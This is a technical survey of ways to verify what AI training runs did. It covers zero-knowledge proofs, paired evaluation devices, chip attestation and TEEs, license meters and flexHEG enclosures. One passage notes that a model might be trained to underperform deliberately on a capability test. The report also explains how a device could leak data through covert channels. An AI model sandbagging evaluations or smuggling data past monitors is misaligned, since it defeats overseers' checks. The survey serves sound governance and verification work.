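Several recent systems prove what data simpler models were trained on. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) covers XGBoost, which builds decision trees from tables of data. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) avoids proving every step of training by showing that the model is close to the best possible one for the data. This shortcut is unlikely to work for large neural networks because they can reach many different solutions from the same data.

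The largest language models in this line of work have 13 billion weights. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reached that size for low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), proving one training step takes two to four minutes on a single data-center chip, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At four minutes per step, proving a million steps would take one chip almost eight years.

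Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a different design could reduce the developer's overhead to 2–10% for a model with 405 billion weights. The developer would commit to the dataset before training and prove only randomly chosen parts of the computation. They estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about three years. The riskiest part is proving how the software calculates the corrections to the weights in the number formats that AI chips use. Nobody has yet done this even for a language model with a million weights.

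## Checking a run without seeing its secrets

Someone has to load the weights, data and code to replay a segment of training, and has to read the training data to search it. A Prover that fears theft will not let a rival do either. Hash commitments alone do not show whether the Prover's records are true or whether the run was allowed.

Researchers have proposed three ways around this conflict, which differ mainly in whom each side has to trust.

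| Method | The Verifier has to trust | The Prover has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral cluster | That a shared machine calculates honestly | That the same machine leaks nothing |
| Paired evaluation devices | Its own device, and simple optical parts it can inspect | Its own device, and the same optical parts |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | The mathematics, and the program that defines what the proof covers | The mathematics, and its own software |

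### The neutral cluster

In Shavit's plan, the Prover and the Verifier share a small cluster of AI chips with no connection to the outside world. The Prover first reports hashes of its snapshots, settings, checkpoints and training data. The Verifier then chooses which segments to replay and which texts to examine, knowing only their hashes.

At an agreed time, the Verifier enters these hashes into the cluster and the Prover enters the plaintext weights, data and code. The cluster hashes the plaintext to check that it matches the Verifier's hashes. It then loads a checkpoint, repeats the next few training steps, and compares part of the result with the snapshot the chip logged. It outputs only "passed" or "failed", and a failure leads to an investigation. The cluster can also test whether the run followed the rule, for instance by searching a sample of the data or running a benchmark on the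 final weights.

The Verifier has to trust the cluster's calculation, because a cluster that always printed "passed" would look the same from outside. The Prover has to trust that the cluster cannot send messages out and has no permanent storage. Shavit suggests that a third party could run the cluster or the two sides could oversee it together. The two sides might need a separate cluster for each type of AI chip, since replays depend on the hardware.

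This could work well between a government and a domestic company, which may both accept equipment from the same supplier. Rival states would have difficulty trusting the chips themselves. Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, argued in 2026 that researchers should mostly stop trying to build complex processors that two such states could both trust (*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*). Researchers have shown that someone can tamper with a chip during manufacture in ways nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Arms-control researchers have also spent three decades trying to build mutually trusted electronics for nuclear inspections, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

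### Paired evaluation devices

Cankaya's alternative is for each side to bring its own computer. The computers stand in an isolated area of the Prover's data center, perhaps as small as three server racks. There are at least three, trusted respectively by the Prover, the Verifier and a third party. They come from different suppliers and run different software, so that one flaw is unlikely to affect them all. A check has five steps:

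1. The Verifier sends the hashes of the records it wants to check over a one-way link.
2. The Prover supplies the plaintext, and optical splitters give every computer the same copy.
3. Each computer checks the plaintext against the hashes, repeats the calculation and tests whether the result complies with the rule.
4. The computers compare their verdicts. If they disagree, no verdict leaves and an investigation begins.
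5. If they agree, both sides receive the same short message.

No message gets out unless the Prover's computer and the Verifier's computer have both calculated it. The Verifier can therefore believe the message, and the Prover can let its rival's computer read its weights. This requires replays to be exactly reproducible, even on different hardware, so that uncompromised computers give identical results.

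Replaying a model also takes fast AI chips, and these may be too complex for a government to trust even when its own side supplies them. Cankaya therefore splits each computer into an *instructor* and an *executor*. The executor, an ordinary AI accelerator, does the heavy calculation. The instructor, a small, secure device, gives it inputs and checks its results. The instructor's tasks, such as comparing bits and checking signatures, are simple enough that engineers could prove the device's logic correct.

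The instructor sends the executor only the starting weights, data and settings, not the final weights the Prover claimed. Suppose the laboratory in the earlier example trained on biological sequences but submits web text as the data for one segment. Correctly replaying the segment with the web text won't produce the recorded final weights. If someone had secretly altered the executor to help the laboratory, and it had those weights, it could return them without doing any training. Because the executor doesn't have them, it can pass only by doing the calculation correctly.

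The order of the instructor's checks also matters. The final weights of one segment are the starting weights of the next, so an executor that replayed the later segment first would already have the correct result for the earlier one. The instructor could prevent this by sending neighboring segments in order or by erasing the executor's memory between them.

Two earlier systems are partial precedents. Cankaya cites TrustGuard, in which a small device checks the work of an untrusted processor before any output leaves. Its prototype took only 3,543 lines of hardware code. CIVET, a system for nuclear inspections, analyzes radiation measurements from a warhead and shows inspectors only a yes-or-no result. Replaying a large model takes far more computation than either system had to handle.

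### Limiting what the devices can leak

The Verifier's computer can read everything the Prover submits, so the design depends on controlling what leaves the isolated area. The incoming link has a laser only at the sending end and a receiver only at the other, so the computers inside cannot reply through it. The Prover also monitors the link for outgoing signals.

Outgoing messages pass through a gateway that the Prover controls. The gateway converts the light to an electrical signal and back, which removes information hidden in the light itself, and it can send messages in batches or at random times so that their timing reveals nothing. Because the Prover could alter messages there, a splitter sends a copy of the gateway's output back to the Verifier's computer for comparison. Both sides have to trust the splitters, but these are just fused glass fibers that either side can inspect under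 a microscope.

The messages should be as short as possible. A written report could express the same finding in many ways, and the choice of words could carry a hidden message. A fixed format that lists only the hashes of suspicious records leaves much less room for this.

Even a failed comparison can leak information, because the Verifier's computer could cause one on purpose. Cankaya counts each failure as a one-bit leak and proposes an agreed limit on such failures. But the choice of which comparisons to disrupt also carries information. Ten deliberate failures among 10,000 comparisons could encode about 111 bits, since there are about 2¹¹¹ ways to choose them. That is less than 14 bytes, but Cankaya warns that even a few bits could matter when a device has access to weights, training data and customer data.

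Cankaya's paper is a working draft, and nobody has built the complete system. The paper does not settle how to install and power the computers safely, how much leakage to accept, or how to tell a deliberate fault from a broken part.

### How zero-knowledge proofs work

With a zero-knowledge proof, no machine that the Verifier controls needs access to the plaintext. The Prover computes the proof on its own chips, and the Verifier checks it on any computer. Shavit rejected this option in 2023 because such proofs could not efficiently cover long sequences of training steps on models with billions of weights. Cankaya treats zero-knowledge proofs as a possible replacement for the evaluation devices once the proofs become practical.

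As Xia and colleagues explain, the Prover first rewrites the calculation as equations between whole numbers. It commits to the weights and intermediate results, then shows that they satisfy the equations. Most of a model's work is matrix multiplication, in which each entry of the result is a long sum. A method called *sumcheck* lets the Verifier check such a sum without adding it up. In each round, the Verifier sends a random number and the Prover's answer halves the problem, so a sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds. A Prover that started with a false total would have to guess the random numbers to keep its answers consistent. For operations that are hard to write as sums, the Prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a table of correct values.

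Producing the proof takes a lot of computing power because it must cover every intermediate result, and AI chips are built for different arithmetic. Proving one step of low-rank fine-tuning for a model with 7 billion weights used about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total. The work fitted on an 80-gigabyte chip only because the software processed one layer at a time.

A proof also covers only the calculation that the Prover chose to submit. The Verifier still needs snapshots or other evidence that the chips performed that calculation and no other.

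### Proofs of inference and proofs of training

*Inference* means running a finished model. A proof of inference shows that a committed model produced a given output, but not how the model got its weights. A proof of training must also cover calculating the corrections and updating the weights, and progress on such proofs has been much slower.

| What the proof shows | Largest model | Reported cost |
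|---|---|---|
| Inference, with the weights hidden | 400.7 billion weights, of which each token uses 16.15 billion | About 111 tokens per second on one H100 |
| Inference, without zero knowledge | 32 billion weights | 41–50 times as long as running the model |
| One step of low-rank fine-tuning | 13 billion weights | About 1,000 times as long as the step |
| That a model reaches a claimed score on chosen text | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds for 512 tokens |

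The first row is FlashProve, Anthropic's system for proving inference of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes both FlashProve and Sable, the system in the second row. If we count two operations per active weight per token, FlashProve proves about 3.6 × 10¹² FLOP of model work per second. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so proving takes roughly 280 times as long as running the model at the chip's full speed. Real systems run below full speed, so the practical overhead is smaller.

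Other projects also target large models. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports one run on a model with 70 billion weights, using proofs of a sample of its layers. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents a framework meant to support DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights.

The last row of the table is *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which calls its method a proof of training. The method certifies how well the finished model does on text that an auditor chooses, so the computation it needs doesn't depend on the length of the run. That could help enforce a cap on capabilities, but not a ban on certain training data, because two models can reach the same score after training on different data. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite a system that proves full training steps, but only for image-recognition networks with tens of millions of weights.

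Many of these systems also prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chips normally do, because AI chips round decimal numbers while the proofs use whole numbers. In Solberg's tests, the whole-number version of the 32-billion-weight model had the same most likely next token as the ordinary version at 86.3% of positions. A company could avoid the mismatch by serving the whole-number version to its customers, but that doesn't help a Verifier check a training run that used ordinary arithmetic.

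Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to prove what arithmetic the chips performed. In their design, the developer's chips repeat a selected step and pass the intermediate results to a proof program. The program compares these results with hashes recorded during training and checks a random selection of the operations, so it doesn't have to repeat the whole step itself. Their estimate of 2–10% overhead covers reproducible training, hashing and storage, but not producing the proofs.

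### Proving only a sample

Cankaya argues that proofs of inference could already be useful despite their cost, because the Prover needs to prove only a random sample of its work. The argument starts from zkLLM, a system that took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100, an older data-center chip, to prove a 13-billion-weight model's pass over 2,048 tokens. At that speed, one chip can produce 86,400/803, or about 108 proofs a day, and 100 chips can produce about 10,800. If the Prover has already committed to all its records and every proof in a random sample is valid, the sampling bound gives

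v ≈ 3/10,800 ≈ 0.028%

With 95% confidence, no more than about 0.028% of that day's requests broke the rule. This bound doesn't depend on how many chips the Prover has. If it has 200,000, the 100 that produce proofs are only 0.05% of them. But if the Prover answers 17 billion requests a day, 0.028% is 4.7 million requests, and the bound doesn't limit how much harm each one could do.

Sampling would help with training, too. Proving 300 random steps of a million-step low-rank fine-tuning run would take one chip 20 hours, while proving every step would take almost eight years. The sample would limit the share of false steps to about 1%. The Prover would have to commit to the weights before and after every step. This remains hypothetical for ordinary training of a frontier model.

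### Long contexts and faulty proofs

One objection is that the sampling argument understates the computation needed to prove long conversations. A model generates text one token at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. Suppose it writes 1,000 tokens in reply to a 10,000-token prompt. If the Prover made a separate proof for each new token, starting from the beginning each time, the proofs would cover about 10.5 million tokens instead of 11,000, or roughly 950 times as many.

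Xia and colleagues point out that newer systems avoid this repetition by proving the whole sequence at once. Proving time still grows with length, but much more slowly. Sable took 253 seconds to prove four separate sequences of 4,096 tokens and 398 seconds to prove a single sequence of 16,384, about 57% longer for the same number of tokens. The Prover could instead commit to the intermediate results for earlier tokens, so that a proof of one new token can start from them. The Verifier would then have to sample the earlier tokens as well, because the proof would not check those results.

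A more worrying objection is that the proof system may be faulty. Someone has to translate the model into equations, known as a *circuit*, and if an equation is missing, a false statement can pass. For example, Sable's arithmetic keeps only remainders after division by a number of about two billion. Two different totals can have the same remainder, so Solberg had to prove that no value in the calculation grows large enough for this to happen. The chance that a false statement passes Sable's main protocol is about 1 in 2¹⁰³, but only if the equations and software are correct.

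FlashProve's developers used Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line, to verify that their protocol rejects false statements and hides the weights. They tested the code that carries out the protocol but didn't formally verify it, so it could still contain mistakes. The Verifier can also require the Prover to keep its committed records, then demand new proofs if someone finds and fixes a fault. A covert adversary who forged a proof would then risk failing a later check.

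In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the Prover commits to all the model's intermediate results. The Verifier picks one output value, checks it against the values that fed into it, picks one of those, and continues back to the input. This takes the Prover milliseconds instead of minutes, and in experiments it reliably detected a substituted model that behaved very differently. But it may miss smaller changes, and each check reveals some of the model's internal values.

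### What each method still reveals

Even if the neutral cluster is perfectly isolated, the Verifier still learns something from the Prover's reports. The number of hashes may reveal the number of checkpoints and training texts, and Shavit notes that the Prover may also have to disclose how far the weights moved between checkpoints. If the isolation fails, the cluster could expose much more.

Limiting how fast data can leak protects model weights much better than it protects ideas. Cankaya considers it realistic to keep hidden channels leading out of a data center below kilobits per second, and wants far stricter limits for the evaluation devices. At 1,000 bits per second, copying 500 billion two-byte weights would take about 254 years. Sending a 5,000-character description of a new training method would take 40 seconds at that rate, or 11 hours at one bit per second.

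A zero-knowledge proof can hide the weights but still reveal how a developer builds and trains its models. According to Cankaya, standard systems for proving inference make the model's architecture public, including its number of layers. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that proofs of training don't hide the training procedure, which is often a trade secret. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have designed a system that would keep the architecture private, but they have not built it.

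Repeated proofs can also reveal the weights. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would expose a closed model's weights. At 10,800 proofs a day, that would take less than two days. FlashProve hides the weights, but each commitment to them supports at most 688,127 batches of proofs. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a successor that doesn't have this limit but needs at least 32 bytes of storage per weight, or 16 terabytes for the laboratory's model.

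With any of these methods, the Verifier also learns the answers to its questions. Asking whether the training data included biological sequences helps check the rule in the example. But a thousand yes-or-no questions about the settings could reveal up to 1,000 bits about how the laboratory trains its models, so the two sides would have to agree on the questions as well as the machinery.

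## What trusted hardware inside the chip can do

Shavit's plan assumes that a chip can prove its identity, refuse unapproved firmware and report which firmware it is running. Nvidia's data-center chips can now do versions of all three, although Nvidia built these features to protect its customers' data, not to let inspectors check on the chip's owner. Each feature relies on the one before it, and the first relies on a secret number inside the chip.

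### From a burned-in key to attestation

A *root of trust* is the part of a chip that all its other security checks rely on and that no other part checks. It needs a secret key, along with code or circuits that nobody can change after manufacture. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the factory fuses a private signing key into each Blackwell chip, and no software, firmware or host computer can read it. Nvidia vouches for the matching public key, so a valid signature shows that a message came from a chip that Nvidia made, but not where the chip is or what it is computing. The signature proves nothing if someone copied the key during manufacture or if Nvidia vouched for another device's key.

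*Secure boot* uses the root of trust to control which firmware runs. When the chip powers up, it checks the firmware for the manufacturer's signature and runs it only if the signature is valid. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the hardware then prevents changes to the firmware until the next reset. The Verifier can conclude that the firmware is what Nvidia wrote, but not that it is free of mistakes. Secure boot also doesn't check the training program, which runs on top of the firmware.

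To find out what software is running, the Verifier asks for an attestation:

1. The Verifier sends a random number, so that the chip cannot reuse an old answer.
2. The chip and its host processor hash their firmware, their settings and the software loaded at startup.
3. They sign the hashes together with the random number.
4. The Verifier checks the signatures and compares the hashes with a list of approved versions.

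Cloud customers use the same procedure before sending secrets, such as a model's decryption key. Nvidia says the check typically runs once, at startup.

Attestation shows which code started, but not whether the rules permitted what the code then did. The laboratory in the earlier example could use the same training program for web text and for biological sequences, and the program's hash would not change. It could also provide accurate attestations for the 8,000 chips in its declared run while training a second model on 2,000 others.

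The program itself can help with the first problem by hashing each batch of data as it loads and signing the hashes. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that are developing signed records of this kind. But the Prover can run other software that keeps no record, so the Verifier also needs a register of chips and some way to account for the chip time that the signed records don't cover.

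### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment (TEE) keeps the attested code and its data separate from everything else on the computer. Nvidia's version extends a TEE in an Intel or AMD host processor to include the AI chip. The host and the chip encrypt the data that passes between them, using temporary shared keys that the system destroys when the job ends. If the protection works, the data center's operator cannot read the weights or interfere with the program.

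The Prover could load its secret weights and data into a TEE along with a checking program that both sides have read. The TEE would then sign only the verdict. This would serve much the same purpose as a zero-knowledge proof with far less computation, but both sides would have to trust the hardware.

| Part | What it shows, if it works | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Burned-in key | A particular chip signed the message | Where the chip is and what it is doing |
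| Secure boot | The chip runs only the manufacturer's firmware | Whether the firmware has flaws, and which programs run on it |
| Attestation | Which code started, with which settings | What data the code used, and what other chips did |
| TEE | Nobody outside read or altered the protected work | Whether the rules allowed the work |

Companies that run their models on other people's computers buy this protection to keep the operators from seeing the models. In compute monitoring, the same product has to withstand a much more capable opponent. The Prover has a reason to want a false attestation, and it may own the data center and keep the chips for years.

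### What the chips of 2026 offer

A TEE that protects a single chip is of limited use for checking a large training run. Nvidia's protection now covers up to 72 linked chips, depending on the generation. Ansari states in the April 2026 survey of proposed mechanisms that the TEEs on AI chips do not yet support work that spans several chips, but that was already out of date.

| Generation | Chips protected together | Traffic between those chips |
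|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | 8 | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | Up to 8 | Encrypted |
| Rubin (Vera Rubin NVL72) | 72 | Encrypted |

On Hopper, Nvidia left out encryption between the chips to improve performance, but attestation covers the eight chips and the four switches that link them. Blackwell's eight-chip protection arrived later than the chip itself. Nertney and Mandakolathur described it in August 2025, but that month's release notes (Nvidia 2025) listed the B200 only for single-chip use. A customer later confirmed, in the Nvidia developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, that they had working eight-chip systems. A Verifier therefore has to check both which chip is in the server and which features the installed software supports.

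Nvidia announced the Vera Rubin NVL72 in January 2026, and VentureBeat described it as the first platform to protect an entire rack. According to Nvidia's product page, the 72 AI chips and their 36 host processors form a single security domain. Nvidia says the system is in full production.

The laboratory's run of 8,000 chips would need 1,000 eight-chip servers or 112 Rubin racks. Nvidia reports that Rubin's network cards can encrypt traffic between racks and have their own secure boot and attestation. The Verifier would still have to combine the attestations from all 112 racks into one account of the run and establish that no other racks took part. So Ansari is wrong about multi-chip support in general, but protecting a rack is still far from verifying a frontier run.

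The protection slows the chips only slightly, at least when they run finished models. When Nvidia tested a model with 397 billion weights on B300 chips, the protection reduced the number of tokens produced per second by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on the workload. The slowdown could be different in training because the chips exchange much more data.

Google Cloud sells protected AI services that use Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips with host processors from AMD or Intel (Lugani and Narjala, 2026). Their announcement, *Verifiable, private AI*, does not cover TPUs, Google's own AI chips. For one of the services, customers can have Intel check the attestation instead of Google. Ansari considers AMD's TEE less relevant to AI governance because its attestation mostly covers the host processor and not the AI chip.

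In October 2026 Nvidia launched Confidential Bare Metal, which lets AI developers run their models on dedicated servers in other companies' data centers without having to trust the operator (Sina, *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据*, 2026). This gives Nvidia a commercial reason to keep improving its defenses against data center operators, and a Verifier would benefit from those defenses too.

Ansari rates measures as currently deployable, near-term, requiring R&D, or speculative. No security mechanism inside the chip is rated currently deployable, unlike measures such as power monitoring, cloud companies' records and export controls. Ansari rates attestation with today's commercial TEEs as near-term, and attestation that could withstand a state with physical access to the chip as still requiring R&D. More recent information on multi-chip support than Ansari had would do little to change that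 last rating, because the obstacle is physical security.

### A meter with renewable licenses

Other proposals would add hardware specifically for enforcing rules. The simplest is a meter, which Aarne, Fist and Withers described in 2024 and Ansari summarizes along with several variants. A small security processor on the chip holds a signed license and counts the chip's work. When the license expires or the chip uses up its allowance, the chip slows down or stops until a regulator issues a new license. In a version from RAND, a chip without a valid license runs at 1% of its normal speed. RAND compares this to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks features on a processor the customer already has.

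Suppose each license allows 10²¹ FLOP. At 40% of its top speed, an H100 would use that up in about 29 days. In the laboratory's run, each of the 8,000 chips performs about 3.75 × 10²¹ FLOP and would need four licenses, or 32,000 for the whole cluster. The regulator could require a new transcript or an inspection before each renewal. It could also refuse to renew the license of a chip smuggled abroad.

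A meter can limit a Prover's total computing, but it doesn't show whether an operation belonged to a forbidden training run or a weather forecast. It also doesn't show which chips worked together, so it can't enforce a limit on the size of a single model. The regulator would have to get that information elsewhere before deciding whether to renew.

The H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and power, and RAND suggests adding logic that stops the chip at a licensed maximum. This would be the cheapest approach, but Ansari considers it the weakest against a determined owner, because the counters are there for debugging and firmware can access them. Nertney and Mandakolathur also explain that the chip turns off its performance counters in the TEE's fully protected mode, because they could reveal what a customer's program is doing. A meter that works alongside the TEE would probably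 need its own protected counter that reports only a total.

Petrie proposes another variant, which would spread 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each able to shut down a piece of essential circuitry. Each block has fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use less than 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari suspects 40,000 would be too few once engineers add protection against tampering, but even blocks five times as large would use only 2.5%. The main drawback is the delay, since Aarne and colleagues expect meters to take five and a half to eight years to become widespread.

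### A limit on how many chips can work together

RAND also proposed a mechanism called *Fixed Set* in 2024, which would let chips exchange data at full speed only within a fixed group, or pod, authorized in advance. Links to any other chip would be very slow. A government could then allow the export of chips for running models while making it harder to combine them into a cluster large enough to train one. Unlike a license, the limit wouldn't need regular renewal or any information about the owner's work.

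Ansari describes a proposal in which links outside the pod would carry less than 1 gigabyte per second, whereas an H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes per second with nearby chips. Suppose the laboratory's 8,000 chips were in 64 pods of 125, each pod training one copy of the model. To combine the results of a step, each chip would have to send about 16 gigabytes to other pods, which would take at least 16 seconds. A step normally takes 9.4 seconds, so the run would last at least 185 days instead of 109.

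That delay is serious, but it doesn't prevent the run. If the developer combined results only every 100 steps, the limit would add less than 2% to the training time. Startups have used such methods to train models with up to 10 billion weights across several continents, and one project exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. Ansari cites research that found it unclear whether these methods can keep up with frontier training. If they can, a bandwidth limit would do little to restrict large runs.

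No existing chip has a built-in limit of this kind, and Ansari rates the idea speculative. Nobody has published an analysis of which limit would stop frontier training and still allow ordinary scientific computing. Adding a limit would probably take about as long as other changes to the chip itself. One way to enforce a pod is to encrypt the traffic and give the keys only to its members. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encrypting all of an H100's fast links would take work equal to about 3% of the chip's computing power.

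### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

The most ambitious design is the *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, much simpler processor. Data and instructions going in and out of the AI chip pass through this *guarantee processor*, which checks them against a set of rules and signs statements about the results. In the strictest version, it can also block work that breaks a rule.

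Checking a training run requires many guarantee processors to work together. The owner declares which chips will exchange data. Each guarantee processor encrypts its chip's output and gives the key only to the processors of the declared chips, so no other chip can take part. Because messages between the processors are trustworthy, they can add up the computation done by the whole cluster. The owner could then prove that a model took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train without revealing the exact figure.

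Petrie and colleagues list many other rules the device could support:

- **Compute:** that no model above an agreed size has ever been trained on a particular set of flexHEG chips.
- **Capability:** that a model scored below a limit on an agreed test, with regular tests during training if necessary.
- **Deployment:** that a model runs only on approved devices, with its safeguards in place.
- **Permission:** that large runs start only after several governments have approved them.

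The compute rule comes closest to proving that a Prover's declaration is complete, which none of the simpler mechanisms can do alone. It covers only chips with the device, so the Verifier would have to make sure the Prover had no other chips. A rule about test scores works only if the test is good. Developers might train a model to do badly on it deliberately, and Petrie and colleagues regard that as a very difficult open problem.

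How strong the enclosure must be depends on its purpose. Tamper evidence is enough for checking past work. To guarantee future behavior, the device has to react before the owner can disable the rules. Sensors in the enclosure would detect a break-in and erase the keys, and could also destroy parts of the AI chip, so a false alarm could ruin a working chip.

Enclosures like this already exist for small security devices. Petrie and Aarne count four products with the highest rating under the American FIPS 140 standard, made by IBM and Private Machines. They know of no public break of any of the four, although someone broke an older IBM device. AI chips are harder to enclose because they give off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which a cooling system has to carry out through the walls. Servers are also difficult to repair if nobody may open them.

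### Prototypes, lead times and cost

By late 2026, public work on flexHEG had produced prototypes of some parts but no complete system. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype, from early 2025, that takes high-resolution measurements of a chip's power use. A year later, Ansari still described flexHEG as technically plausible but without a working prototype.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that chip companies would need one to four years to add the hardware to their leading designs. The older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful at the frontier. The whole process would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts serious work, so if work started in December 2026, it would end between 2030 and 2034. Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centers that companies are building this decade.

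They therefore also consider adding the device to existing servers. The most promising place is the network card, which already handles the traffic between servers and which data centers can replace without changing the AI chip. Amazon uses network cards it designed itself. But a device outside the chip is easier to bypass and would need its own enclosure. Software in a TEE would be even quicker to deploy, and Petrie and Aarne suggest it as an interim measure while more trustworthy hardware is being developed.

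There is no good estimate of what the hardware would cost. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that developers would tolerate extra costs of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with strong support from leadership. Whether engineers can meet those limits will depend mostly on the enclosure and on how much traffic the guarantee processor must handle.

### When the owner has the chip

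All these designs put a security device in the hands of the party it is supposed to constrain. Researchers with physical access have already broken TEEs in commercial use, so an attestation can no longer be assumed true. Vendors generally respond that they don't claim their products resist such attacks. Nertney and Mandakolathur, for example, list "sophisticated physical attacks" as out of scope.

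Ansari replies that a treaty needs only tamper evidence. A state with a specialized laboratory could probably defeat an individual chip, but doing the same to thousands would be slow and expensive. Suppose a Prover had to tamper with 1,000 of its 20,000 chips to hide a run. If inspectors could recognize the damage, examining 59 chips at random would give them a 95% chance of finding at least one that had been tampered with.

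The argument about scale works well against physical attacks, but not against flaws in software or firmware, which can affect every chip of the same model and may leave no marks. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that researchers sometimes find serious flaws of this sort in TEEs. Updates can fix them, but the Verifier would have reason to doubt attestations from before the fix. Petrie and Aarne also think that states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, and that it is hard to estimate the cost per device, which the argument about scale depends on.

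### Distrust of the chipmaker

Relying on a chip's attestations requires trusting the company that made it, which is subject to its own government's laws. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export controls. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or any means of remote shutdown, and argued that such a "kill switch" would be dangerous because hackers could exploit it.

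Nvidia's denial may well be true, but a Chinese inspector has no easy way to confirm it. Nvidia also has to satisfy the US government, and it has separately said it would do more to comply with export controls and monitor more closely who buys and uses its products. Having Intel rather than Google check the attestation doesn't help with this problem, since both are American companies. The United States would have the same worry about attestations from Chinese chips, and in a bilateral agreement each side would probably be inspecting chips that its rival had made or could influence.

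The flexHEG design moves trust from the AI chip to a guarantee processor. The processor's design would be public, and companies other than the AI chip's maker could produce it. Aarne and Petrie (2025) argue in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that the design's most distinctive advantages are in international governance, where the two sides may have no third party they both trust.

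Publishing a chip's design doesn't prove that the factory followed it. Someone could make a small, hidden change to the silicon at the factory, which could affect every chip in a production run. Ansari thinks states pose a more serious threat this way than by attacking individual chips. Petrie and Aarne, like Baker and colleagues, propose scanning a random sample of chips. Petrie and Aarne also suggest using chips with a regular, reprogrammable structure, in which hidden changes may be easier to spot, or giving each device three guarantee processors from different manufacturers that vote on every decision.

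Cankaya objects that nobody can reliably find such changes in mutually trusted processors, and the same objection applies here. Voting seems the best of these precautions, since it doesn't depend on finding them. It requires at least two manufacturers that are not working together, and Petrie and Aarne warn that a single bad processor might still sabotage the AI chip. A guarantee processor is much simpler than an AI chip, but it has to handle encryption, updates and general-purpose programs, which makes it far more complex than the electronics that nuclear inspectors have managed to agree on. Monitoring from outside the chip, for instance with network taps, would reduce how much the two sides have to trust inside it.

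### Who can change the rules

A flexHEG device needs updates to fix security flaws and keep up with new training methods. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip could stop working unless its owner installs an update regularly, perhaps every three months. Whoever approves the updates would then have great power over the owner, because they could add a rule the owner never agreed to or withhold the next update and let the chips stop. A regulator that issues licenses for a meter would have the same power.

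A government could use remote shutdown against a rival state during a crisis, or against its own critics. Ansari also mentions the risk that large AI companies would influence the rules to keep out competitors. Countries that import their chips have the most to fear, so Ansari rates remote shutdown as politically speculative even where the engineering is plausible.

Petrie and colleagues would let the parties choose who controls the rules, from the chip's owner alone to a group of states that must agree on any change. They would also keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger the destruction of chips remotely. This is sensible, but it doesn't stop the approving states from withholding an update. Requiring unanimity would prevent one bloc from imposing a new rule, but it would also let any member block an urgent security fix. If updates were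 mandatory, a single veto could shut down everyone's chips.

The parties could avoid much of this danger by using the hardware only to verify. The device would report what the chip had done, the owner would approve the device's updates, and no outsider could stop the chip. The other side would need to check each update, because the owner could otherwise install one that produced false reports. The other side would also learn about a violation only after it happened, as in Shavit's plan.

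## Monitoring AI chips from the outside

The Verifier can also treat the AI chips as untrustworthy and disregard what they report about themselves. It relies instead on separate devices that record the data entering and leaving a group of chips, measure how much power the chips use, or test whether their memory is empty. These devices can be far simpler than an AI chip, and data centers can add them to the chips they already own, which could avoid the expense of replacing those chips. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost about $120 billion. However, the Verifier has to infer what the chips did from indirect evidence, which leaves a larger margin of error.

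Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. The first three are security features inside the chips, network taps, and analog sensors such as power meters. The other three, which depend on people, are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies.

Each layer is meant to detect violations on its own, so that a Prover would have to get past all six. The three technical layers are not yet good enough for that. The layers that depend on people could start soonest, and they would also protect the others, because altering a chip design or bypassing a tap requires staff who might reveal it. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's paper on Gemini lists 1,254. Baker and colleagues warn that this protection will weaken if AI takes over more of the work.

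### The secure gateway

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a detailed design for the second layer, a *secure gateway device* that would sit between an AI cluster and the outside world. If all outgoing data has to pass through the gateway, and the Prover can later account for all of it, the Prover cannot have taken a secretly trained model out of the cluster. The Prover could still use the chips to train such a model, but it would be of little use while it remained inside.

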